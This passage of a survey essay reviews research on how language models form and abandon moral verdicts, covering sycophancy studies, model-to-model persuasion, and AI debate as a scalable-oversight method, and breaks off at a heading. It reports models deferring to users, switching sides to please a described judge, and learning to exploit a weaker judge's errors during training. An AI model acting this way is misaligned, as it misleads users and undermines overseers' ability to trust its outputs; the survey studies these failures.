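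The arrangement of the instructions mattered even more. When models had to choose a verdict from a list, they gave the same verdict under different arrangements of the same instructions only 67.6% of the time. Verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases, especially those where the model had blamed nobody. A thoughtful person might also waver over those cases, but probably not because the instructions were rearranged.

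Assigning a model a persona can also change its verdicts and how readily it gives them up. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models invented personas that combined age, gender, country, class, politics and personality. The models then judged 131 relationship conflicts that had divided human raters. Politics and personality affected the verdicts most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the person describing the conflict least, and authoritarian-right personas most. When personas that disagreed debated for up to five rounds, authoritarian ones reached agreement less often.

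### Arguments between models

*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024), an early study, tested whether one model could talk another out of its decisions in 100 ambiguous scenarios. The two most persuadable models, both now obsolete, changed almost half of their decisions. Persuasion had little effect in clear-cut cases.

Later models could still change their answers substantially. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired models from different companies to discuss 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. When the other model used information to persuade them, the figures were 72.7% and 27.2%. These figures combine the dilemmas with the safety questions, which were requests that one model accepted and another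 refused, so the rate for moral questions alone could be higher or lower. The models also did tasks in which their choices implied a position, as booking a vegan restaurant might. After the debates, about 40% of each model's choices changed, so Claude's actions changed more than its stated answers.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models judge 1,000 contested posts from the same forum. Both models gave a verdict at the same time, read each other's explanation, and tried again for up to four rounds. They were told to find the correct verdict and not to change theirs merely to agree. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash initially disagreed about 464 posts. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 of them and GPT-4.1 on six. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet initially disagreed about 339 posts. Claude changed its verdict on 282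 of them and GPT-4.1 on 31.

In these results, GPT-4.1 appears to rarely abandon a verdict it has already given. But when the models took turns, and GPT-4.1 could read the other model's verdict before giving its own, it conformed strongly to that verdict. A user is therefore more likely to get a chatbot's independent opinion by asking for it before offering their own.

The models also came to cite more of the same values. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the values in their explanations rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that stayed deadlocked. This may not show that their values converged, because a model that switches verdicts may just adopt the reasons that usually accompany the new one.

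### What makes a model give way

When a model changes its answer, it may have responded to a good argument, given way to pressure, or adopted the user's view, and all three can produce the same output.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied what influences whether models change their answers, other than the quality of the reasons. They asked eight models to answer 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed them an argument for a different answer. The models typically moved 30% to 50% of the way toward an answer one or two points from their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way toward one four or more points away. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness explained little of this gap. This resistance makes it harder to talk a model into something monstrous, but it also makes it harder to correct a model whose basic principle is badly wrong.

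The supposed source of a view also mattered. The researchers took an answer the model had not preferred and told it that the answer had previously come from the model itself, the user, or another AI. GPT-4o adopted the answer 91% of the time when it was attributed to GPT-4o, 44% when attributed to the user, and 17% when attributed to another AI. These differences were much smaller in newer models. In group discussions, the more capable models usually kept their position when two of three others opposed it, though some gave way when all three did. The others were copies of the same model, so even their unanimous opposition was weak evidence, as with Elga's advisers who always think alike.

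Pressure can change models' moral answers even when it includes no argument. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured the other answer, without saying why. This reversed about 37% of moral answers. On factual questions, the models followed such claims more often when they pointed to the right answer, but on moral questions it made almost no difference whether the claims pointed to the benchmark's answer or away from it. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad. Yet the models' original moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing between two options would produce. If their answers had no connection with the benchmark, they would follow pressure toward it and away from it equally often, so the similar rates are poor evidence about whether models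 recognize better moral answers.

To test whether models adopt the user's view, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the narrator, then used a model to retell each from the other person's side. On average, 11 models cleared both narrators of fault in 48% of the pairs. A model with unusual moral views would not produce this result if it still blamed one side. A generally lenient model might, because it would clear both people without adopting either one's view. But leniency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that seven models were more agreeable or noncommittal when they answered a user than when they judged the same act independently.

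*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. Excluding those stories lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but the problem remained substantial. DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before answering, sided with both narrators less often than DeepSeek V3 (49% against 66%).

### A test with strong and weak arguments

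Researchers could separate the three behaviours by varying the argument, the pressure and the user's opinion independently. They would first ask the model about a dilemma several times in fresh conversations, without mentioning the user's opinion, to learn its usual answer and how often that answer varies by chance. Suppose it usually answers that eating farmed chicken is permissible. The table shows what should happen next if only one kind of influence affects the model.

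| What the user writes | Responds only to good arguments | Responds only to repeated pressure | Adopts the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says once that eating chicken is wrong | Stays | Stays | Changes |
| Repeats this many times without a reason | Stays | Changes | Changes |
| Quotes a weak argument that it is wrong, without giving an opinion | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Quotes a strong argument that it is wrong, without giving an opinion | Changes | Stays | Stays |
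| Quotes the strong argument but says they reject it | Changes | Stays | Stays |

The last row is there because a model may guess that people agree with the arguments they quote. The strong argument could be Jane's comparison between dogfighting and chicken farming. A weak one might be that chicken used to be a luxury, so people shouldn't eat it every day. Both should be the same length, since a longer argument might persuade just by saying more. People on both sides of the question should grade them beforehand, so that "strong" doesn't just mean that the researcher likes the conclusion. The researchers would then repeat the test with arguments for the opposite conclusion, using dilemmas where the model starts on the other side.

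Running this test doesn't require knowing whether eating chicken is wrong, because people can often recognize a false premise or an irrelevant reason even when they disagree about the conclusion.

Real models will respond to a mixture of influences, so it matters how often they change their answers after strong and weak arguments. One model might change its answer after 40% of strong arguments and 35% of weak ones, and another after 25% of strong arguments and 5% of weak ones. The second changes its answer less often, but it is five times as likely to do so after a strong argument as after a weak one. For the first, the ratio is only about 1.1, so a changed answer is almost no evidence that the argument was strong.

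Geng and colleagues tried several persuasion techniques, which allows a rough comparison with real data. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers in response to information and 64.4% in response to endorsements from prominent people, a ratio of about 1.1. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 27.2% and 15.1%, a ratio of 1.8. This suggests that Claude was more selective as well as firmer, although an endorsement is sometimes reasonable to consider.

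On factual questions, researchers can measure separately how often a model gives in to disagreement and how well it uses evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, challenged four small models with either bare disagreement or a note containing evidence. Training the models to resist the disagreement often made them worse at using the evidence. On one fact-checking task, a Llama model abandoned correct answers 33 percentage points less often after this training, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 percentage points less often. One explanation, from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, is that deference to users depends partly on the same internal components as useful updating. A developer who measured only how often a model gave in could therefore fail to notice that training had made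 it worse at responding to reasons.

Simple remedies can also fail. *SWAY* (2026) reports that telling a model not to be sycophantic sometimes made it more sycophantic. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), rewarding a model for its moral argumentation made it less likely to change its verdict when the options were reordered (6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%). But the share of conflicts in which it sided with both narrators barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%.

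### What each failing costs the user

Suppose Eric has quarrelled with his sister and thinks they are equally likely to be at fault. He describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which takes his side. In the paired stories, the models cleared both people 48% of the time, so they cleared the person at fault at least that often. Even if they always cleared the innocent person, they would be at most about 2.1 times (1/0.48) as likely to support Eric when he is right as when he is wrong. The chatbot's support should therefore raise his confidence that he is right from 50% to at most 68%. If he treats it as an independent opinion, he will become much surer than that.

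A chatbot that gives in to pressure also deprives Eric of objections. He may give a weak argument for eating meat, repeat it twice, and leave thinking it survived a challenge. His inconsistency about dogfighting never comes up, and his existing values seem to him better supported than they are.

If a chatbot never changes its answer, Eric may still learn something from its reasons, but he can't correct its mistakes, including any misunderstanding of what he values. Any movement toward agreement has to come from him. The people in Tomaino's pilot studies who thought an AI's position was fixed would have been nearly right about GPT-4.1 in its debates with Gemini.

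### Whether the chatbot needs values of its own

A chatbot can help Eric without having a settled opinion about chickens, by presenting Jane's case, then the best reply, and asking which premise he rejects. Lawyers and debating coaches do this for positions they don't hold. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tests part of this ability by asking models critical questions about 200 ambiguous dilemmas and grading how well they defend their reasoning, not which verdict they reach. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence and found that most graded verdicts: 75% compared them with a reference answer, while 41% checked their consistency.

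One advantage of the chatbot having an opinion is that, if it commits to a principle, Eric can test the principle against other cases and see whether the chatbot accepts the consequences. An assigned position can serve the same purpose if the chatbot keeps to it until it meets a good objection. The chatbot must also tell Eric that the position is assigned, because otherwise he may mistake the exercise for advice.

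A chatbot still needs some standards of its own for deciding which objections are relevant, whether an argument is good enough to mention, and when a user's factual claim needs correcting. These standards should not depend on which side Eric takes. The chatbot can remain undecided about how much a chicken's pain matters, but it should point out the same flaw in an argument whether Jane or Eric makes it.

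## AI debate with a human judge, when there is no answer key

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a less capable judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Each system has an opponent to point out the weaknesses in its case, whereas someone who argues with a single chatbot relies on the chatbot to point out its own.

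### How the game works

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information.
5. The winner gains exactly as much as the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

Alice and Bob can be copies of one system that learns by playing against itself, as the best Go programs do. They can also give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

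Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge only has to check one fact about passports, rather than compare everything about the two places. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska.

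Debate rewards honesty only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and his colleagues had some reason to expect this, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story against an honest opponent who needs to expose only one flaw.

They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve. With one system proposing solutions, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as a large sudoku. With two opposing systems and enough turns, the judge can in theory handle any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an enormous amount of time.

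Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the judge has time to test only one number, and Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

| Disputed range | True number of primes | Alice's claims about the two halves | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
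| 9–16 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

Alice's figures for the halves must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of those figures is false too. After four rounds, the judge only has to notice that 9 is 3 × 3. Each doubling of the range adds one round, so a range of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

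Debate needs a final step that the judge can check and the debaters cannot fake. Irving and his colleagues observed that debating the result of a coin toss is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

### Results on questions with known answers

Researchers usually test debate on questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. They compare it with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single AI adviser that argues for a wrong answer half the time.

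In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and software checked whether the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

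Debate had a clear advantage in that experiment because it gave judges evidence they could not otherwise see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Kenton's team also noted that consultancy is probably easy to beat, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

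Two later experiments recruited people whose beliefs could mislead them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows how often the human judges were right.

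| Study | Judges | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Mixed | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. It was clearly better than consultancy, which uses a single adviser, for the mainstream judges, but its smaller advantage among sceptics could be due to chance. Consultancy did the most damage when the adviser argued against a judge who was already right, and about half of those judges gave up their correct answer.

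Carro's results are encouraging but less impressive than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and about two in five of its members were still wrong at the end. Combining several judges' votes and giving confident judges more weight brought accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

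In these experiments, debate could still sway judges who held false beliefs. But the judges were evaluating factual claims, and the debaters could point to facts that conflicted with their beliefs.

### Training and newer protocols

These experiments used debate to help a judge with one question at a time. Irving and his colleagues wanted to use it for training, which gives a system many chances to find its judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging a stronger one. When the judge assessed answers without a debate, the stronger model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. Adding a critic that argued against the answers kept the judge reliable for longer and led to better mathematics. The researchers also had to constrain the debaters, because the critic could otherwise learn to exploit the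 judge too.

Another weakness is the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice can break an easy question into many difficult sub-claims, at least one of which is false. In the game about primes, Bob could always find the mistake, but here he may be unable to find it even when he knows that her conclusion is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives Bob a different task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each one is. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If her conclusion needs ten independent sub-claims to be true and Bob gives each a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Bob has then cast serious doubt on the conclusion without having to say where the mistake is. An honest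 estimator can always defeat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover is sure to succeed only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn its conclusion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol with a stronger guarantee, under which Bob can efficiently find a flawed sub-claim in any wrong claim. It also proves that no protocol can find the flaw with substantially fewer human judgements if it uses only people's verdicts and no information about how they reach them. Further progress therefore depends partly on understanding how people judge.

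### When the last step is a value

All these protocols assume that the original claim is either right or wrong and that correct human judgements about its parts will reveal which. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether truth would still have the advantage outside domains where statements are easy to check. Irving and his colleagues thought a person could reasonably believe that debate works for identifying pictures of cats and dogs but not for complex moral questions, because people might not give up mistaken moral sentiments.

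Ruth and Daniel's disagreement about killing one person for a 0.9 chance of saving five shows where the difficulty arises. Alice argues for the act on the grounds that it saves 4.5 lives on average, and that killing someone is less than 4.5 times as bad as letting someone die.

Bob first replies that the chance of success is only 0.5. Alice produces records of similar cases, and the judge can see that 0.9 is right. Bob then objects that her principle would allow a surgeon to kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others. Alice answers that people would start to avoid hospitals, and that this would kill more people than the organs saved. This is partly a factual claim, so the debaters can examine it in the same way. Bob could change the example to a surgeon nobody would ever catch, but then the judge would have to weigh killing against letting die in the new case too. Eventually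 Alice and Bob agree about the facts and the arithmetic, and disagree only about whether killing is more than 4.5 times as bad as letting someone die.

The debate has been productive so far. It has corrected a factual error, tested a principle against another case, and reduced a broad moral question to a single comparison. But it doesn't end in something the judge can check, like 9 = 3 × 3. Even if both follow every step correctly, Ruth, who gives killing and letting die equal weight, would side with Alice, and Daniel, with his tenfold weight, would side with Bob.

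The verdict shows whether the judge's weight was below 4.5 after this exchange. A realist may treat it as some evidence about the correct weight if the judge has good moral intuitions, but the debate does not show who has them. For an anti-realist, it is a report of the judge's own values, made with better information than before. On either view, a skilful debater may have temporarily shifted the judge's weight without giving a good reason.

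### Whether different judges should agree

Judges with different values should still be able to agree about the chance of success and about which conclusions follow from which weights, but they should agree on the verdict only if their weights fall on the same side of the threshold. If the act had a 0.9 chance of saving 20 people instead of five, the threshold would be 18, and both Ruth and Daniel would side with Alice. Their agreement would not show that they shared a basic principle, any more than the ethicists' agreement about particular laws did.

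Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Suppose 101 judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a fact. The majority then has about a 98% chance of being right. Now suppose 60% of the population thinks killing is more than 4.5 times as bad as letting die. The majority of 101 people chosen at random also has about a 98% chance of siding with Bob, but this shows only that the panel usually reflects the population it came from. If the other 40% have the better principle, a larger panel will reject it more reliably.

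A system trained on such verdicts would learn which values its judges hold. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) looked for this tendency in existing models, using 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions with no answer key. Before some of the debates, the researchers described to a model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its usual answer, then asked which side it preferred to defend. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely switched when they were given no description.

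The actual judge was another AI model, instructed to be objective. It reached the same verdict on a given question about 85% of the time, even though different models were debating. Carro's team concluded that the judge's prior beliefs probably influenced its verdicts heavily, but on many of the questions one side may simply have had the better case. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the same debates to judges with different values. When the models took turns, the judge also tended to favour whichever debater spoke second, so its verdicts partly reflected speaking order rather than values or reasons.

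### Answers people would give after reflection

Perhaps debate should aim for the answer Daniel would give on reflection rather than the one he would give now. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggest defining the right answer as the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and help in noticing their own biases. They compare this to reflective equilibrium and treat debate as one way of approximating it. On this definition, Daniel's verdict after a good debate is evidence of what he would conclude after much longer thought.

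How good that evidence is depends on Daniel. Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. It will improve a judge's answers if the judge gives up a prejudice once someone exposes it. But if the judge welcomes any argument that supports the prejudice, a debater's best strategy is to supply more such arguments, and the answers will get worse. They suspected that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability, and did not know whether most people are above it.

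This is why they wanted social scientists to study debate. No theorem about the game can show how readily people abandon a bias, whether practice makes them better judges, or whether someone who judges scientific debates well will also judge moral ones well. They proposed experiments with people as the debaters, since the AI systems of 2019 could not yet debate in ordinary language. In one early trial, a layperson misunderstood the question and chose the lying debater, and the honest debater never noticed the mistake. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI continued this work later that year, looking for ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts.

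Irving and Askell expect some people and cultures to disagree about what is right even after ideal reflection. They suggest that an AI system that recognizes such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate further. Waiting is often sensible, but in the case Ruth and Daniel disagree about, it amounts to taking Daniel's side, because the five people will die. Irving and Askell acknowledge that waiting is sometimes impossible, as when a car's brakes fail and the driver has to swerve left or right.

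### Hidden premises and inconsistencies

Debate can be worth having even if it never settles how bad killing is. Its main advantage over a conversation with one chatbot is that each debater benefits from mentioning whatever the other left out. If Clara heard a debate about the trolley switch, one side would have a good reason to mention the principle that lets her keep her judgement. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, a forum post on aligning AI with human values, favours debate because it allows the deliberation that reflective equilibrium requires, and warns against hoping for universal moral agreement.

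This advantage has limits. Neither debater has much reason to question an assumption they both rely on, or to mention a third option that would help neither side. A debate also follows only one line of argument, and Irving and his colleagues worried that this might not work for judgements that depend on combining many considerations, as moral judgements often do.

A change in what the judge rewards might help. Irving and his colleagues proposed that a debater should be able to win by admitting ignorance and showing that the ignorance is justified. A judge could likewise reward Alice for showing that the answer depends on whether killing is more than 4.5 times as bad as letting die. Ruth and Daniel could both accept that conclusion, and each could then work out what it implies for them. (Some cooperative protocols, such as the one in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*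 (2026), have AI systems look for the decisive point of disagreement together.)

### How to test this without an answer key

Khan, Rahman and Carro all used factual questions in their experiments with human judges, so their results do not show whether debate exposes hidden premises in moral arguments. Irving and Askell point out that researchers can sometimes use a partial answer key. Perhaps nobody knows which applicant deserves a job, but most people agree that an applicant's name should not affect the decision. Researchers could therefore test whether debate makes judges less likely to favour applicants because of their names.

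A similar experiment could work for basic moral principles. Researchers would recruit judges with opposing values, such as Ruth and Daniel, and record their verdicts and reasons. They would then prepare arguments on both sides, each containing a hidden premise or an inconsistency. People on both sides would have to agree beforehand that these flaws were real. Each judge would be randomly assigned to read a debate, talk with a single adviser, or read a plain list of the same considerations. Without the list, researchers could not tell whether debate helped because the debaters opposed each other or just because it supplied more information.

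Afterwards, the researchers would ask the judges to identify the flaws and apply their principles to new cases, and ask those who still disagreed to say exactly what they disagreed about. If debate works as its defenders hope, judges who read a debate should do better on all three tasks than those who read the list. Ruth and Daniel should both be able to say that they differ over how much worse killing is than letting die, even if they still reach opposite verdicts. The order of the speakers should make little difference. If the judges become more confident but no better at finding the flaws, debate has probably amplified the views they already held.

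The researchers should not treat convergence in the judges' verdicts as success in itself, since one debater may have been more persuasive than the other. They could check by having the debaters swap sides. If the judges then moved toward the opposite conclusion, the debater's skill would explain the judges' agreement better than the merits of the principle would.

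## Questioning, joint inquiry and mediation instead of persuasion

In a debate, each AI system tries to win, so the judge may side with the better debater. Some researchers propose that the AI not argue for any conclusion. Instead, it could question a user's reasons, help users live by values they already have, or write a statement that people who disagree could all accept. These formats remove the instruction to persuade, but the system's choice of what to ask or write can still influence people.

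### An assistant modelled on Socrates

In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates asks people to define something, usually a virtue, and questions them until they find a fault in their answer. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) adapts this method for SocrAI, an AI assistant that Lara first proposed with Jan Deckers. The user first gives a tentative answer to a moral question. SocrAI then asks questions to check whether the facts are right, the terms are clear and the conclusion follows. It can also describe what the main ethical theories say about the issue and warn users that tiredness or noise may be affecting their judgement. Users make the decision themselves, and the practice should help them reason better without the assistant.

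Lara contrasts SocrAI with advisers that ask users to pick their values from a list and then derive recommendations from those values. Someone could use such an adviser for years without understanding how its recommendations follow from the values they picked, or reconsidering those values.

SocrAI is supposed to be neutral about which values people should hold. One might object that it would only make people better at arguing, whatever they concluded. Lara replies that many widely accepted moral positions would fail a test for consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts. Freivogel's simulations give this reply only limited support, since every individual claim fit into some coherent set of views.

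The assistant is also less neutral than it sounds. Lara holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal perspective that gives everyone's beliefs and interests equal consideration. A father could meet this requirement by arguing that all parents may favour their own children. If he thinks his daughter's interests simply count for more than a stranger's, his view conflicts with SocrAI's starting assumptions.

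Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, object that the real Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They would give users several AI mentors, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, who would argue with the user and with one another. They accept that this would make moral thinking harder and consider that good. Their proposal brings back advocacy but divides it among several mentors. Whoever selects the mentors would still strongly influence which views the user took seriously.

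### Advisers that follow the user's own values

An adviser might avoid imposing its own values by learning the user's. But people's values often change, and *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* points out that people may not recognize all the values they hold. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) examines what such an adviser should do when its picture of the user conflicts with what the user now says.

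Lang's adviser models both the user as they are and the person they want to become, then gives the advice it predicts will bring the two closer together. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian who wants to give up meat again asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. The adviser reminds her of her aspiration, and she replies that she doesn't hold those values. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may just want an excuse to eat the meat.

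Lang uses the term "Anchoring Problem" for the difficulty of choosing which version of the user to follow. If the adviser "drops anchor" and keeps to the user's earlier values, it may hold her to something she no longer believes. If it "chases the horizon" by accepting whatever she says now, it may help her rationalize every temptation.

Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user question each other's claims and give reasons for their own. Suppose a user begins to doubt utilitarianism after being advised to give more to charity. The adviser might ask what he felt when he heard the advice, why the theory no longer seems right, and whether he had ever found his beliefs too demanding before but lived up to them anyway. If he feels he has betrayed himself, that would suggest weakness of will, while feeling distant from the old belief would suggest a real change. Lang admits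 that such signs can mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, though readers see that his new loyalty is better than the rule he is breaking. If the evidence is unclear, the adviser should not change its models until it learns more.

The adviser may demand a fuller explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. The user only has to show that his values have changed, not that the new ones are better. Demanding an explanation is a reasonable protection against impulse, but it favours the values he started with, much as a heavy weight on faithfulness does in the formal model of reflective equilibrium. Someone whose values drifted a little each year for no good reason might never have to explain the change.

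Lang also worries that users may believe what the adviser tells them about themselves even when it is false, and then change to fit the description. Co-reasoning gives them a chance to object, but that helps less if they assume the machine knows them better than they know themselves.

### Inquiry instead of persuasion

*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) sets out a research plan for conversations in which a person and an AI reason together. Most formal models of dialogue treat it as a contest in which each side builds its arguments separately and cannot attack its own. In an inquiry dialogue, the person and the AI can build arguments together, and each can attack arguments it proposed. The AI's role is to explore the possible ethical positions with the user, and it can also learn the user's values for later decisions.

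This approach has some psychological support. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* draws on Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's theory that reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments. According to the theory, people reasoning alone mostly look for support for what they already think, but they do better in discussion if everyone wants to find the right answer.

The plan relies on templates for common kinds of argument. In one template, the arguer claims that in certain circumstances an action will achieve a goal and so promote a value. This template comes with sixteen critical questions, including whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action would harm some other value. The AI uses such questions to draw out missing premises and find objections.

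A rule then determines which statements are currently winning. A statement wins if nobody has attacked it, or if every attack on it is losing. In an example that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give, a user wants to make abortion illegal because all humans have a right to life:

1. Nobody has attacked her argument yet, so it is winning.
2. The AI objects that a ban would violate a woman's right to choose. Her argument is now losing.
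3. She says that the right to life takes precedence. This blocks the objection, so her argument is winning again.
4. The AI asks why it takes precedence. Until she gives a reason, her argument is losing.

The final step is a problem for terminal values and basic moral principles. If her ranking of the two rights is basic, she has no further reason to give, so her argument loses as long as the question stands. A user with the opposite ranking would lose in the same way if the AI asked her why choice comes first. The rule is sensible for factual claims and derived principles, but for basic principles it makes the result depend on who has to answer the last "why".

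Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues recognize that people often cannot resolve conflicts between rights, so they have the AI turn to consequences. In their example, the user asks for evidence of both good and bad consequences, but the AI mentions only a benefit, citing studies showing that giving women the choice reduces poverty in developing countries. The AI might also ask the user whether she supports the death penalty. If she does, she has contradicted her claim that all humans have a right to life. She could resolve the contradiction by exempting people who have killed or by turning against the death penalty, and the AI leaves that choice to her.

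### Questions about distant strangers

Suppose Martin tells a chatbot that he has no duty to give money to strangers overseas, and the chatbot may only ask questions. It asks why, and he says that most aid is wasted. It asks whether he would have a duty to give $300 if he knew the money would save a child's life. He says no, so waste was not his main reason.

The chatbot asks Martin whether he ought to ruin a $300 coat to pull a drowning child out of a pond. He says of course he should. It asks what the difference is, and he answers that the child in the pond is right in front of him. It then asks about a child drowning on another continent, whom he could save by pressing a button that costs him $300. Martin admits that he would have to press it, so distance doesn't explain his view either. When the chatbot asks what does explain it, he says that the pond contains one child, but overseas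 there will always be another, and nobody can have a duty to keep paying forever. Finally, it asks how much he would have to give before he had done his share, and he says perhaps 2% of his income.

This conversation was productive because Martin found that two of his reasons did not support his view, and he can now say that it rests on a limit to how much morality can demand. The chatbot made no claims, yet he went from accepting no duty to give to accepting a duty to give 2% of his income, and different questions could have led him to a different conclusion.

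| What the chatbot asked | How the question steers | What it could have asked instead |
|---|---|---|
| Would he ruin a coat to save a drowning child? | It starts from a case in which the duty is obvious. | Does he owe a stranger as much as he owes his sister? |
| Would he press the button? | It presents one rescue with a definite end. | Would he have to press it every hour for the rest of his life? |
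| How much must he give to have done his share? | It assumes that he has a share. | Does an endless demand leave him with any duty at all? |

Even asking what the difference is puts pressure on one side. Martin had to justify treating the pond and the donation differently, while nobody had to justify treating them alike. If he had run out of answers, there might still have been a difference he could not put into words. The order of the cases also matters, as it did when Clara considered similar ones.

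Lang doubts that a Socratic AI could be completely open about values, since something has to determine which questions it asks. Steering by questions may also be harder to notice than steering by argument. Martin supplied every answer himself, so the conclusion will feel like his own. Lara expects people to be more motivated by conclusions they have worked to reach, and to trust a machine's observations more than a human teacher's. Both would be advantages if the questions were fair, but they would also make an unfair set of questions more effective.

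The chatbot could reduce the problem by telling Martin why it chose each question, asking him for a case that supports his view, and using questions from people who disagree about the duty.

An experiment could measure how much a chatbot steers people when it only asks questions. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four chatbots. One would argue for a duty to distant strangers and one against it. The other two would only ask questions, one from a list written by people who believe in the duty and the other from a list written by people who reject it. If the views of the two groups that were asked questions ended up as far apart as those of the two groups that heard arguments, questioning would steer people as strongly as arguing. Questioning might still be the better method if it left people able to explain their views more accurately and helped them find more of their own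 inconsistencies.

### The Habermas Machine

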